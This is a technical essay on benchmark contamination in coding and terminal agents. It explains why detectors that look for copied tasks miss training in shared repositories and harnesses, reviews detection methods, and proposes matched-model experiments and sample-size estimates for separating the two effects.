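Four of the benchmarks (DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon) came out after Surge had collected its training tasks, so nobody could have modelled the tasks on them. The model improved least on SWE-bench Pro, whose format and harness matched those used in training. If it had mainly learned the format and harness, it should have improved most there.

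That ordering is weaker evidence than it looks. The gains on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ by 9.9 points, with a standard error of about 7. SWE-bench Pro may also have had less room for improvement, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If agents could never pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%, and the gain of 4.7 points would close nearly half of the gap to that maximum. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 closed a similar share, 45%, of the gap to a perfect score.

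The starting model, Kimi K2.7 Code, was already specialized for coding and resolved 60.1% of SWE-bench Pro. It had probably practised on many similar tasks, so it may have had little left to learn about the format. The experiment measures what 1,700 more tasks add to such a model, not how much of the original 60.1% came from familiarity with this kind of task.

Mehta and colleagues also compared attempts at tasks that the model failed before training and solved afterwards. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The untrained model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. It was also more careful to test what the specification asked for and to protect existing features. When it had nothing to check its answer against, it built its own reference, such as a compressor to test a decompressor.

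Mehta and colleagues describe these as general engineering habits. The habits are useful in ordinary work, but they also suit the training tasks, which give the agent a detailed specification and use a hidden grader to check each requirement. Several of the six benchmarks reward the same thoroughness. An agent that has learned to satisfy every line of a specification may improve much less on vague user requests. The examples are also selective, since they come only from newly solved tasks, some of which the agent may have solved by luck.

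Other features of the study limit how much it can prove:

- **Single runs.** Mehta and colleagues trained the model once and ran it once on each benchmark.
- **Public baselines.** The starting scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from other testers. On DeepSWE, Surge's own test of the untrained model gave 26.5%, which would make the gain larger, at 16.9 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Surge never tested the untrained model.
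- **Small benchmarks.** The gain on SWE-Marathon is a rise from one task to five out of 20, and on Terminal-Bench 4 from none to five out of 66. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the two are not independent.
- **Possible shared repositories.** Mehta and colleagues checked that no training task copied or derived from a benchmark task. They don't report a check for shared repositories.

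The evidence for transfer between harnesses is the weakest. It comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has only an outside baseline, and from four additional tasks in SWE-Marathon.

The evidence for an overall improvement is stronger. The pooled gain is 7.0 points (95% interval 3.0 to 11.0) when Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 are counted as one benchmark. The three independent benchmarks that came out later also show a significant gain when pooled (p = 0.004). Without the two benchmarks that have public baselines, p is still 0.02. Mehta and colleagues chose the final version of the model in advance and tuned no training settings on the benchmarks.

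Surge has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because data that improves general skills is worth more to customers than data that raises one score. An independent replication would be useful, particularly since the study trained no second model on ordinary mined tasks for comparison. The results support the view that training on a familiar format can improve performance on new benchmarks, but they don't show that Surge's tasks do this better than others.

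Earlier work by the same group, which Mehta and colleagues cite, is a cleaner test in one respect, because the training involved no software engineering. Training on long office tasks that used many tools raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Practice on GitHub issues can't explain that gain, but better tool use and more persistence could. An agent trained on SWE-bench-like tasks would learn both of those along with the format.

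## Why contamination detectors find copied tasks and miss shared environments

An agent can practise in a benchmark's repositories and harness, and on the same kind of task, without training on any of the benchmark's tasks. A standard contamination check will then probably find nothing, which is the correct result for a check that looks for copied tasks.

The usual question is whether one particular item was in the training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, write the detector as a function of a model M and an item x. A perfect one would give

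f(M, x) = 1 if x was in the training data, and 0 if it wasn't

Researchers call this membership inference. Suppose an agent was trained on thousands of Django issues in SWE-agent, but not on `django__django-11999` or any other task in SWE-bench Verified. A correct detector would output 0 for all 500 tasks, meaning that none were in the training data, however much that training raised the agent's score. A more accurate detector would output 0 more reliably, but it still wouldn't detect the effect of that training.

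### Searching the training data: two SymPy bugs

Developers who have the training data can search it for the test tasks. An invented example shows what such a search picks up.

Suppose the test task is a SymPy issue in SWE-bench's format. SymPy's `latex()` function, which turns an expression into typesetting code, omits the brackets around a negative number raised to a power. The gold patch changes the method `_print_Pow` in `sympy/printing/latex.py`. The practice task is a synthetic bug in the style of SWE-smith. A program has deleted a line from the matrix-printing method in the same file, and a language model has written an issue about the rows running together.

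Although the two tasks have different bugs and fixes, an agent that solves the practice task learns that SymPy keeps this code in one file, with a separate `_print_` method for each type of expression. That is most of what it needs to find the bug in the test task.

The simplest search compares identifiers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on models trained by NVIDIA, describes removing duplicates from a pool of four software engineering datasets by matching the repository name and the starting commit. The two SymPy tasks have the same repository name but don't match, because the practice task starts from a recent copy of SymPy and the test task starts from the commit just before an old fix.

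Another approach is to look for shared sequences of words or tokens. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses sequences of 13 tokens to check training data against two code-writing benchmarks, and defines a leakage ratio:

leakage ratio = |G_e ∩ G_x| / |G_e|

Here G_e is the set of 13-token sequences in a benchmark item (the prompt and its solution), and G_x is the set in a training sample. A copied item has a ratio close to 1.

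Suppose both SymPy issues include the lines `from sympy import Symbol, latex` and `x = Symbol('x')`. Without punctuation, that is eight words in a row, too few for a 13-word match. A search for eight-word sequences would find one match. If the test issue has 195 words, the average for SWE-bench, it contains 188 eight-word sequences, and the shared sequence is about 0.5% of them.

Embeddings can catch a paraphrase that shares no long sequence. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

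cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a later NVIDIA report, combines this with word matching. NVIDIA cut each text into overlapping windows of 512 bytes and took the highest cosine similarity between any two windows. From the closest candidates for each benchmark question, NVIDIA sent a pair to a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, if its cosine similarity was at least 0.75 or if it shared at least half of the question's word sequences. NVIDIA removed a training item only if the judge called it contaminated and rated the severity at least 3.

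Both SymPy issues are about the output of `latex()`, so they might well reach the judge. A judge that checks for copied questions would classify them as different bugs and keep the practice task.

NVIDIA also stripped out boilerplate that runs through a whole dataset before comparing the texts. This is sensible because repeated instructions would otherwise produce matches everywhere. But instructions that a harness repeats for every task are also the kind of text this step removes.

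A canary string is a long random string that a benchmark's makers put in its files, asking developers not to train on any document that contains it. If the string turns up in the training data, or a model can recite it, somebody has probably copied the files. A canary would miss the synthetic SymPy bug, because the bug comes from SymPy's own code, which never contained the string, and nothing in the procedure would add it. Canaries also miss some instance-level contamination. The Django ticket and merged change behind `django__django-11999` are older than SWE-bench, so a canary in the benchmark's files would not mark them.

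### A careful check of terminal tasks

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, which makes almost 5 million pairs. No pair shared a sequence of 13 words. The team also computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair's five-word sequences, which is the number of sequences in both texts divided by the number in either. The highest value was 0.006, where identical texts would score 1.

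A looser search, which also counted mathematical symbols, found 405 pairs sharing eight consecutive tokens. More than half involved a set of cipher puzzles, and most of the others involved Terminal-Bench. The team pooled the closest pairs from all its searches and gave 190 of them to a judge model, which compared the goals, starting conditions, data, constraints and completion criteria in the full task descriptions. The model classified none of the pairs as contaminated or uncertain.

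This is good evidence that the team didn't train on copied or lightly reworded test tasks. The judge was also instructed that shared tools, domain knowledge, terminology or common ways of working don't count as contamination on their own. This rule is right for finding copies, but it excludes everything an agent could carry over from a shared environment.

The team used the Terminus 2 harness both to collect training trajectories and to test the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training raised the score by 14.2 points, to 55.8%. The contamination search can't show how much of that gain came from practice with Terminus 2 or with terminal tasks in general. Some of it probably reflects broader skill, since the pass rate also rose by 11.7 points on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office work done through software tools.

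*Tmax* (2026) reports that none of the training tasks in another set of terminal tasks shared a 13-token sequence with a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the same appendix, it reports that models did worse in the Terminus 2 harness than in a simpler one, and suggests that small models struggle with Terminus 2's complicated tool format. If so, practice with the format should raise scores, but the 0% overlap does not measure how much practice a model has had.

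These searches can also miss instance-level contamination because they compare task descriptions, not trajectories. For example, if Shen and colleagues' teacher model displayed fixes to test issues while browsing Django's code, the searches would not find those fixes.

### Tests that need only the model

Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they look for signs of it in the model's behaviour.

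**Token likelihood.** A model tends to assign a high probability to text it has trained on. Averaging over the whole text gives a blurry signal, because most words are easy to predict anyway. Min-K% therefore uses only the least likely tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

where E contains the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Take a text of ten tokens with k = 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is the average of −3.91 and −3.00, or −3.45. If training on the text raised them to 0.30 and 0.40, the score would rise to −1.06. A high score suggests that the model has seen the text.

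**Completion.** The tester shows the model the beginning of an item and asks for the rest. The statistic is the share of n items that the model completes exactly:

EM = (1/n) · Σ 1[completion = the real remainder]

This test revealed MATH-500 in Qwen2.5's training data. The closest equivalent for coding agents is the recall test by Chen and colleagues, who sorted the models' answers into four grades: no valid recall, the right files or symbols, the logic of the repair, and details of the patch or tests. Only the last grade resembles completing a text, and there is no particular reason to expect an agent that has practised on other issues in the project to reach it.

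A related approach measures how similar an agent's finished work is to the gold patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks that includes refactoring, reports scores of 0.10 and 0.16 on two similarity measures for Claude Opus 4.7's successful refactorings, and 0.08 and 0.14 for GPT-5.4's. These scores are far too low for copied patches, but an agent that knew the repository well and wrote its own solution would score just as low.

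**Ordering.** Benchmark files list their items in a fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should find it no more likely than any other. The tester computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order, then again for many random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 199 shuffles is as likely under the model as the published order, p = 1/200 = 0.005. The test fails if the order is predictable, for example because the tasks are sorted by project and issue number. It also can't detect reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves, because each attempt usually has its own context, so the model doesn't see the tasks one after another as they appear in the file. It can't detect practice on new SymPy bugs either, because they aren't in the file.

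*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same task in separate sessions. A model that has memorized the solution should produce the same answer every time, whereas one that is really reasoning should vary somewhat. This test could give false alarms on small bug fixes. Several competent programmers might write nearly the same six lines for `django__django-11999`, and an agent that knows Django would go straight to the same file each time.

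Any of these tests can come back negative for two reasons, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out. The benchmark may be clean, or the test may be too weak. They model the behaviour of a partly contaminated benchmark as a mixture:

Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

P₀ is the distribution of test results for unseen items, P₁ is the distribution for seen items, and α is the share of items the model has seen. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. With m items and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest share that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

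α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and e = 0.5, this gives 0.22. If a model had trained on 100 of the tasks, the test would more likely than not detect it, but would still miss it fairly often. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula was unreliable when it gave small sample sizes, so it is only a rough guide. When contamination is purely environment-level, α is zero, so a larger sample or a better score can't help.

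The formula also needs unseen items for comparison, and these should resemble the test items as closely as possible to avoid false alarms. Shihab and colleagues require such matched controls and assume that training on some items doesn't change the model's behaviour on the others. Practice in a shared environment violates this assumption. If training on synthetic SymPy bugs makes every SymPy issue a little more predictable, the scores of the test issues and the unseen SymPy issues rise together. The difference between them stays at zero, so the formula doesn't detect the effect of the environment.

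Controls from other projects wouldn't cancel it, but then the test could mistake familiarity with SymPy for training on its test tasks.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves fainter traces

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning lower the loss

−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

on the training text itself, which is the quantity that likelihood tests measure. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead. The issue is only part of the prompt, the gold patch need not appear anywhere, and the reward for a whole attempt doesn't single out the lines that match the real fix.

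Detectors also miss shared environments in agent training because training programs normally leave tool outputs out of the loss, since the model didn't write them. A trajectory may be full of Django's source code, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it. The exception is the small amount of code that can appear in the model's own commands. For example, the harness used by Liu and colleagues edits files by replacing one string with another, so the model must write the old lines as well as the new ones.

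Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They took 128 MATH-500 problems that Qwen2-7B sometimes solved and used 64 of them in training. One copy of the model was fine-tuned on worked solutions. Another was trained by reinforcement learning on 640 problems, including the 64, and was rewarded almost entirely for correct final answers. The table gives the AUC of two likelihood tests, which is the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen training problem above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

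| Training | AUC, average loss | AUC, Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, equivalent to one pass | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning, equivalent to two passes | 0.49 | 0.50 |

After two passes, fine-tuning was easy to detect, but reinforcement learning went undetected even though it had changed the model. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the 64 training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the unseen ones, leaving a gap of 8.2 points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). More than half of the widening came from the fall on unseen problems, which is hard to explain as memorization, and 64 problems is a small sample. The training was also short, and the 1,150 attempts per task in Liu and colleagues' overfitting experiment might leave a clearer trace.

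During reinforcement learning, the loss on the worked solutions rose by 0.56 for the training problems and by practically the same amount for the unseen ones. A likelihood test measures the difference between the two groups, so it missed a large change that affected both.

Contamination should be easier to detect in agents fine-tuned on a teacher's trajectories, because that training does use likelihood. The tester would need the trajectories, though, since the test issues alone may not have been training targets. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a test for robots. The test counts a trajectory as training data if a large enough share of its steps were in the training set, and each step includes the observation, the action and the instruction. Two Django trajectories with different issues therefore share no steps, even if both begin by opening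 the same directory.

### Self-Critique, LaRA and other detectors for reinforcement learning

Several groups have looked for other traces. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's answers to a problem until they follow one or a few paths, and Tao and colleagues' method, Self-Critique, tests for this:

1. The model answers a problem, always choosing the most likely next token.
2. The model sees its answer and gets an instruction to solve the problem another way.
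3. For each token in both answers, the tester computes the entropy H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) over all possible next tokens v. The entropy is low where the model was almost certain what to write.
4. The tester compares the two sequences of entropies, E₁ and E₂.

The score is

cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter answer / length of the longer answer)

A high score means the model followed much the same path even after being told to take a different one, which suggests it had been trained on the problem.

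To test the method, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA. They trained models with reinforcement learning on some problems from four sets and held back others. Two sets were the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, and the other two contained artificial logic puzzles. The method's average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while Min-K% scored 0.49 and 0.42 on the same models. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, half of them used in training, so a single AUC on either set has a standard error of about 0.09.

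If the scores of seen and unseen problems follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to e ≈ 0.74 in Shihab and colleagues' formula. At that accuracy, a detector would have an 80% chance of detecting contamination only if about 75 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks had been in the training data.

That result didn't hold up well when Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, tested Self-Critique on eight models trained with reinforcement learning. Its average AUC was 0.51, compared with 0.70 for their own method, Min-kNN Distance. Min-kNN Distance samples 32 answers to a problem and measures the distance between two answers as the number of characters or tokens that would have to change to turn one into the other. It then takes each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the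 ten smallest, which should give a lower figure for problems the model practised in training.

Min-kNN Distance detected reworded training problems almost as well as exact copies, and its AUC on one model fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. On a model trained on both mathematics and code, its AUC was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for code. Self-Critique's AUC on the code problems was 0.47. These problems were answered in a single response and did not involve repairing a repository.

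Zhang and colleagues also measured how much reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers to problems it hasn't practised. They counted three-word fragments of reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200 of training, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for practised problems and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones, an increase 69% as large as that for practised problems. Most of the narrowing thus came from practising mathematics in general, and a detector must exclude that part to identify the practised problems.

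Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked inside the model instead of at its answers. Their method creates similar versions of a question and blanks out key information in each. It then takes three measurements at every layer of the network: how far the model's internal state moves when the information disappears, whether it moves in the same direction as for the similar questions, and how much it varies when the blanked question is reworded. The first measurement, for example, is

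(S₀ − μ) / σ

where S₀ is the size of the shift for the original question, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the similar ones. The final score averages all three measurements over all the layers, after comparing them with typical values for unseen questions.

They tested LaRA on three open models, with 30 practised and 30 unseen mathematics problems for each.

| Model | LaRA, AUC | Self-Critique, AUC | Practised problems LaRA caught, at 5% false alarms |
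|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 0.70 | 19% |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 46% |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 | 0.42 | 4% |

LaRA did well on one model and little better than chance on another. With so few problems, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.06 to 0.08. LaRA also needs the model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

The practised and unseen problems often came from different sources, so a detector could partly be detecting differences in style or difficulty. Gwak and colleagues took practised problems from each model's training set and unseen ones from AIME 2026. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with the four public models in their study. Shihab and colleagues recommend checking whether a classifier that sees only the text can tell the two groups apart. All six comparisons in their own first audit failed this check because the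 groups came from different collections.

None of these three studies tested agents that use tools. Running Min-kNN Distance on SWE-bench Verified would take 32 attempts at each of 500 problems, or 16,000 in total. Self-Critique would also be awkward to apply, because once the two runs issue different commands, the tools return different output and the two entropy sequences no longer describe comparable moments. Pretraining exposure is another obstacle. Most of SWE-bench Verified's gold patches are in public collections of code, and both Tao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found practised problems harder to detect when the model showed more signs of having seen them in pretraining.

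Another approach compares a model with the version saved before reinforcement learning. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) measures how much the model's success rate and behaviour on a problem changed. Training an agent on other Django issues could also raise its success rate on the test issues, so a large change wouldn't prove that it had trained on the test issues themselves.

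### Matching repositories instead of tasks

Developers can easily search for shared repositories, and some already do. Liu and colleagues screened their data by repository, and *Nemotron-Cascade* excluded every training task from a repository in SWE-bench Verified. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) excluded all training tasks from the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. Any of these rules would catch the synthetic SymPy bug if SymPy were on its list of repositories. Developers could compare harnesses and task formats in the same way.

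But this usually requires the training data, or at least an accurate list of its contents. BenchChecker's test for whether a model has trained on a repository's code is a partial exception. Every closed model in that study tested positive for all of SWE-bench Verified's repositories, so the result doesn't distinguish those models. It also doesn't show whether any of them practised fixing bugs in Django as an agent.

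A match also shows only that the model was exposed to a repository, not that its score is inflated. Measuring how exposure affected the score requires comparing scores. A repository search would flag Shen and colleagues' Django and SymPy specialists equally, but only the Django specialist clearly did better than the general model on its own repository.

Mehta and Chen's experiment shows what a repository search can miss. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super with reinforcement learning on software tasks, in versions of OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model gained 6.3 points in OpenCode (95% interval 2.4 to 10.6) and 5.6 in a repeat run. In Terminus 2, which it hadn't trained in, it gained 1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4). The 4.7-point difference has a standard error of about 3, so it could be due to chance, but one would expect such a difference if part of the gain depended on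 the harness.

The clearer result concerns Nemotron's adjustable reasoning effort, which has nothing to do with repositories or tools. Mehta and Chen trained the model at medium effort. On new tasks from repositories they had kept out of training, it gained 8.6 points at medium effort (6.4 to 10.8) but only 2.4 at full effort (−0.2 to 5.1). Their main benchmark tests used full effort, so this setting didn't inflate those scores. If they had tested at medium effort, readers could easily have taken the whole 8.6 points for a general improvement in coding, and searching for shared tasks or repositories would not have revealed the mistake.

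## How to measure the two kinds separately

To measure how much practice raised an agent's score, a tester compares that score with the agent's score on a reference, a second set of equally hard tasks without the suspected contamination. As in Dekoninck and colleagues' definition of contamination, the choice of reference determines which kind the comparison can detect.

### One score and three references

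Take an invented agent that scores 60% on a benchmark. With no helpful exposure it would have scored 40%. Knowing the benchmark's repositories adds 5 points, knowing the harness adds 6, and having trained on the test tasks adds 9:

40 + 5 + 6 + 9 = 60

A tester who can't see this breakdown has to infer it from the agent's scores on other tasks.

| Reference tasks | Help the agent still has | Score | Drop from 60% |
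|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same repositories, same harness | Repositories and harness | 51% | 9 |
| New tasks, new repositories, same harness | Harness | 46% | 14 |
| New tasks, new repositories, new harness | None | 40% | 20 |

The usual comparison, which uses fresh tasks from the same repositories, detects 9 points of contamination and misses the other 11. If the tester then reports 51% as the clean score, readers who use it to predict how the agent will do in unfamiliar code with other tools will expect 11 points too much. Running only the test in the last row detects all 20 points but doesn't show how many came from each kind of contamination.

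*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses "in-domain validation" for a test on new tasks in the training environment and "cross-domain evaluation" for a test in other environments.

The invented example assumes that every reference is as hard as the original benchmark. If the fresh tasks were 4 points harder for everybody, the first comparison would give 13 points instead of 9. The tester could correct for this with a control agent that had no exposure, since it would also lose 4 points on the fresh tasks and the tester could subtract them. Nearly all released models were trained on data from GitHub, so such agents are hard to find and the cleanest approach is to train them.

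### Training eight matched models

The full experiment starts with eight copies of one base model. Each copy gets a different combination of three exposures:

- half of the benchmark's tasks, or none of them
- other tasks from the benchmark's repositories, or tasks from elsewhere
- training attempts in the test harness, or in a different one

All eight copies make the same number of attempts, and unrelated tasks fill any gaps. In the invented example, they would score as follows on the benchmark tasks used for the first exposure.

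| Trained on the test tasks | Extra practice in the repositories | Trained in the test harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | No | 45% |
| No | No | Yes | 46% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 51% |
| Yes | No | No | 49% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 54% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 55% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 60% |

The main effect of an exposure is the average score of the four copies that had it minus the average of the four that didn't. For the test tasks, that is

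(49 + 54 + 55 + 60)/4 − (40 + 45 + 46 + 51)/4 = 54.5 − 45.5 = 9

The same calculation gives 5 for the repositories and 6 for the harness.

Real effects may not simply add up. An agent that remembers a fix may already know which file to open, so knowing the repository would help it less. If the two copies exposed to both the repositories and the test tasks scored 51% and 57% instead of 54% and 60%, training on the test tasks would add 9 points for an agent new to the repositories and 6 for one that knows them, an interaction of −3. The main effect would be 7.5, which is wrong for both agents. Publishing all eight scores is therefore better than publishing only three averages.

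Each copy should also attempt the half of the benchmark that stayed out of training, then repeat every test in the second harness. Training on a Django task also gives the agent some practice in Django, so if a copy trained on one half improves on the other, part of its gain isn't memory of particular fixes. Comparing results from the two harnesses shows whether the first was simply easier to use.

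Adding familiarity with the task family as a fourth exposure would raise the number of copies to 16. Train-before-test avoids the extra copies by first giving every model the same practice on that task family.

Experiments with coding agents have mostly varied one exposure at a time. The SymPy and Django specialists had extra practice in a repository, while the multi-harness study trained every copy in the same four harnesses. One likely reason is the compute needed to vary exposures together. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter agent for 90 updates of 2,880 attempts each, or 259,200 in total. Eight such runs would need about 2 million attempts. Fine-tuning on a few hundred trajectories takes much less compute, but may not have the same effects as reinforcement learning.

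### How many tasks the comparison needs

Let *p* be the typical score and *d* the difference to detect. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each of two independent groups needs

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

tasks. For a 5-point difference near a score of 50%, this gives 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in each group, only differences of about 9 points would be detectable.

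The eight-way design uses data efficiently because all eight copies contribute to every main effect. About 393 independent attempts per copy would give 1,570 on each side of a main-effect comparison. The standard error of an interaction is twice as large, so detecting a 5-point interaction takes four times as many attempts as detecting a 5-point main effect.

Testing two copies on the same tasks reduces the number, since tasks that both solve or both fail add little noise. If *q* is the share of tasks on which they disagree, the requirement becomes

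n = 7.85 × (q − d²) / d²

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) provides some realistic values of *q*. Arjmandi ran the same model in two harnesses on 80 tasks, twice each. The results differed between harnesses in about 22% of the pairs of attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 and 12% with GPT-5.5. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 700 tasks at the first rate and 400 at the second. Arjmandi deliberately included many tasks on which agents' results differed, so an ordinary benchmark might need fewer.

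Clustering pushes the number back up. Tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. With *m* tasks per repository and a correlation of ρ between them, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 20 tasks per repository and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises 1,570 tasks to about 3,060. For repositories of unequal size, *m* is the sum of the squared task counts divided by the total number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Django, SymPy and Sphinx alone bring *m* to (231² + 75² + 44²)/500 ≈ 122. With the same ρ, the benchmark's 500 tasks would carry about as much information as 70 independent ones. The correction applies to claims about new projects, which are the claims that matter for environment-level contamination, but not to claims about the benchmark's 12 projects.

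In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) simulated a paired test that treats repositories as clusters. For an even gain of 5.2 points, its power was about 60% with 72 tasks from 18 repositories and about 90% with 200 tasks from 20. So few tasks are enough partly because the small model under test solves only about one task in five and most of its results never change. In eight runs on 128 tasks, it failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time.

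When the simulated gain was confined to four repositories, power fell to 16% and 25%. Practice in a few repositories would produce that kind of concentrated gain. Nguyen's rule also requires at least three repositories to improve, which is sensible for accepting a better agent but would reject a gain that came entirely from Django. A tester looking for repository familiarity should name the suspect repositories in advance and compare those, because choosing them afterwards risks false positives. In the simulations, dropping the worst tasks after seeing the results raised the false positive rate to 32% on the small panel and 41% on the large one.

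Repeating attempts is a poor substitute for adding tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models five times on 100 tasks. The 95% intervals were ±0.4 to ±1.9 points across reruns of the same tasks, but ±3.3 to ±5.5 points across different samples of tasks.

Average success rates also varied between training runs in the Harness-S experiments by Zhang and colleagues, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.8 points across three runs. If randomness in training gave the success rates of eight copies a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each main effect would have a standard error of at least 1.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 1.1 points, however many test tasks there were.

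### AppWorld's familiar and unseen apps

Some benchmarks hold out part of the environment, so any trained agent can give a rough comparison. In AppWorld, an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps, for example to pay a roommate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), the Test-Normal set has 168 tasks in apps that also appear in training. The Test-Challenge set has 417 tasks and requires Amazon and Gmail, which are absent from training. Both sets use the same kind of task and the same way of operating apps, so the unseen apps are a fair analogue of unseen repositories.

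Pu and colleagues collected published scores on both sets. The first five agents in the table had reinforcement learning on AppWorld.

| Agent | Model | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY (Pu and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 86.9% | 67.6% | 19.3 |
| LOOP | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 47.2% | 25.4 |
| GVPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |
| SAGE | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 50.1% | 21.9 |
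| SALT | Qwen2.5-32B | 66.2% | 36.8% | 29.4 |
| ESAT, fine-tuned on simulated app responses | Qwen3-14B | 75.2% | 58.5% | 16.7 |
| ACE, model not trained | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.2% | 57.3% | 18.9 |
| CUGA, model not trained | GPT-4.1 | 73.2% | 57.6% | 15.6 |

Contamination can't explain all of the gaps, because agents whose models had no AppWorld training also lose 16 to 19 points. Test-Challenge is evidently harder than Test-Normal. Comparing agents with similar Test-Normal scores is more informative. LOOP, GVPO and SAGE score within about a point of CUGA on Test-Normal, but 7.5 to 10.4 points below it on Test-Challenge. Familiarity with the training apps could explain the shortfall, but so could CUGA's stronger model, which may cope better with any unfamiliar app.

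Pu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by testing one model before and after reinforcement learning. They average the scores over four attempts at each task, with the same limits on turns and text.

| Model | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| After training | 83.2% | 66.1% |
| Gain | +50.8 | +46.4 |

The gap between the two sets is 17.1 points after training, but it was already 12.7 points before. Only the remaining 4.4 points can be a gain from training that is specific to familiar apps, and the standard error is probably 3 or 4 points. Although the agent trained on just 90 tasks and attempted each one 2,880 times, it kept about nine-tenths of its gain in apps it had never used.

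One reason may be that AppWorld lets agents look up how an app works. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the behaviour of their Harness-S agents there. The untrained agent read an app's documentation before first using a function in 23% of attempts, compared with 38% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 68% after Harness-S. In one example, the Harness-S agent had practised resetting a password in the payment app Venmo and later did the same in Amazon. Reading the documentation, unlike remembering Venmo's commands, works in any app.

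The size of the gap also depends on the test settings. With the limits used in training, Pu and colleagues' agent scored 79.5% and 54.6% on the two sets, a gap of 24.9 points. Doubling the permitted turns and allowing more text cut the gap to 17.1 points without further training. AppWorld's split doesn't measure harness familiarity, since each agent can use the same harness for both sets.

### New rooms, new games and new phone apps

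ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) describes its unseen split as 134 games set in rooms that don't appear in the familiar games. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the split's held-out tasks belong to the same six task types. An agent can therefore have plenty of practice at heating objects before it is tested in a new kitchen.

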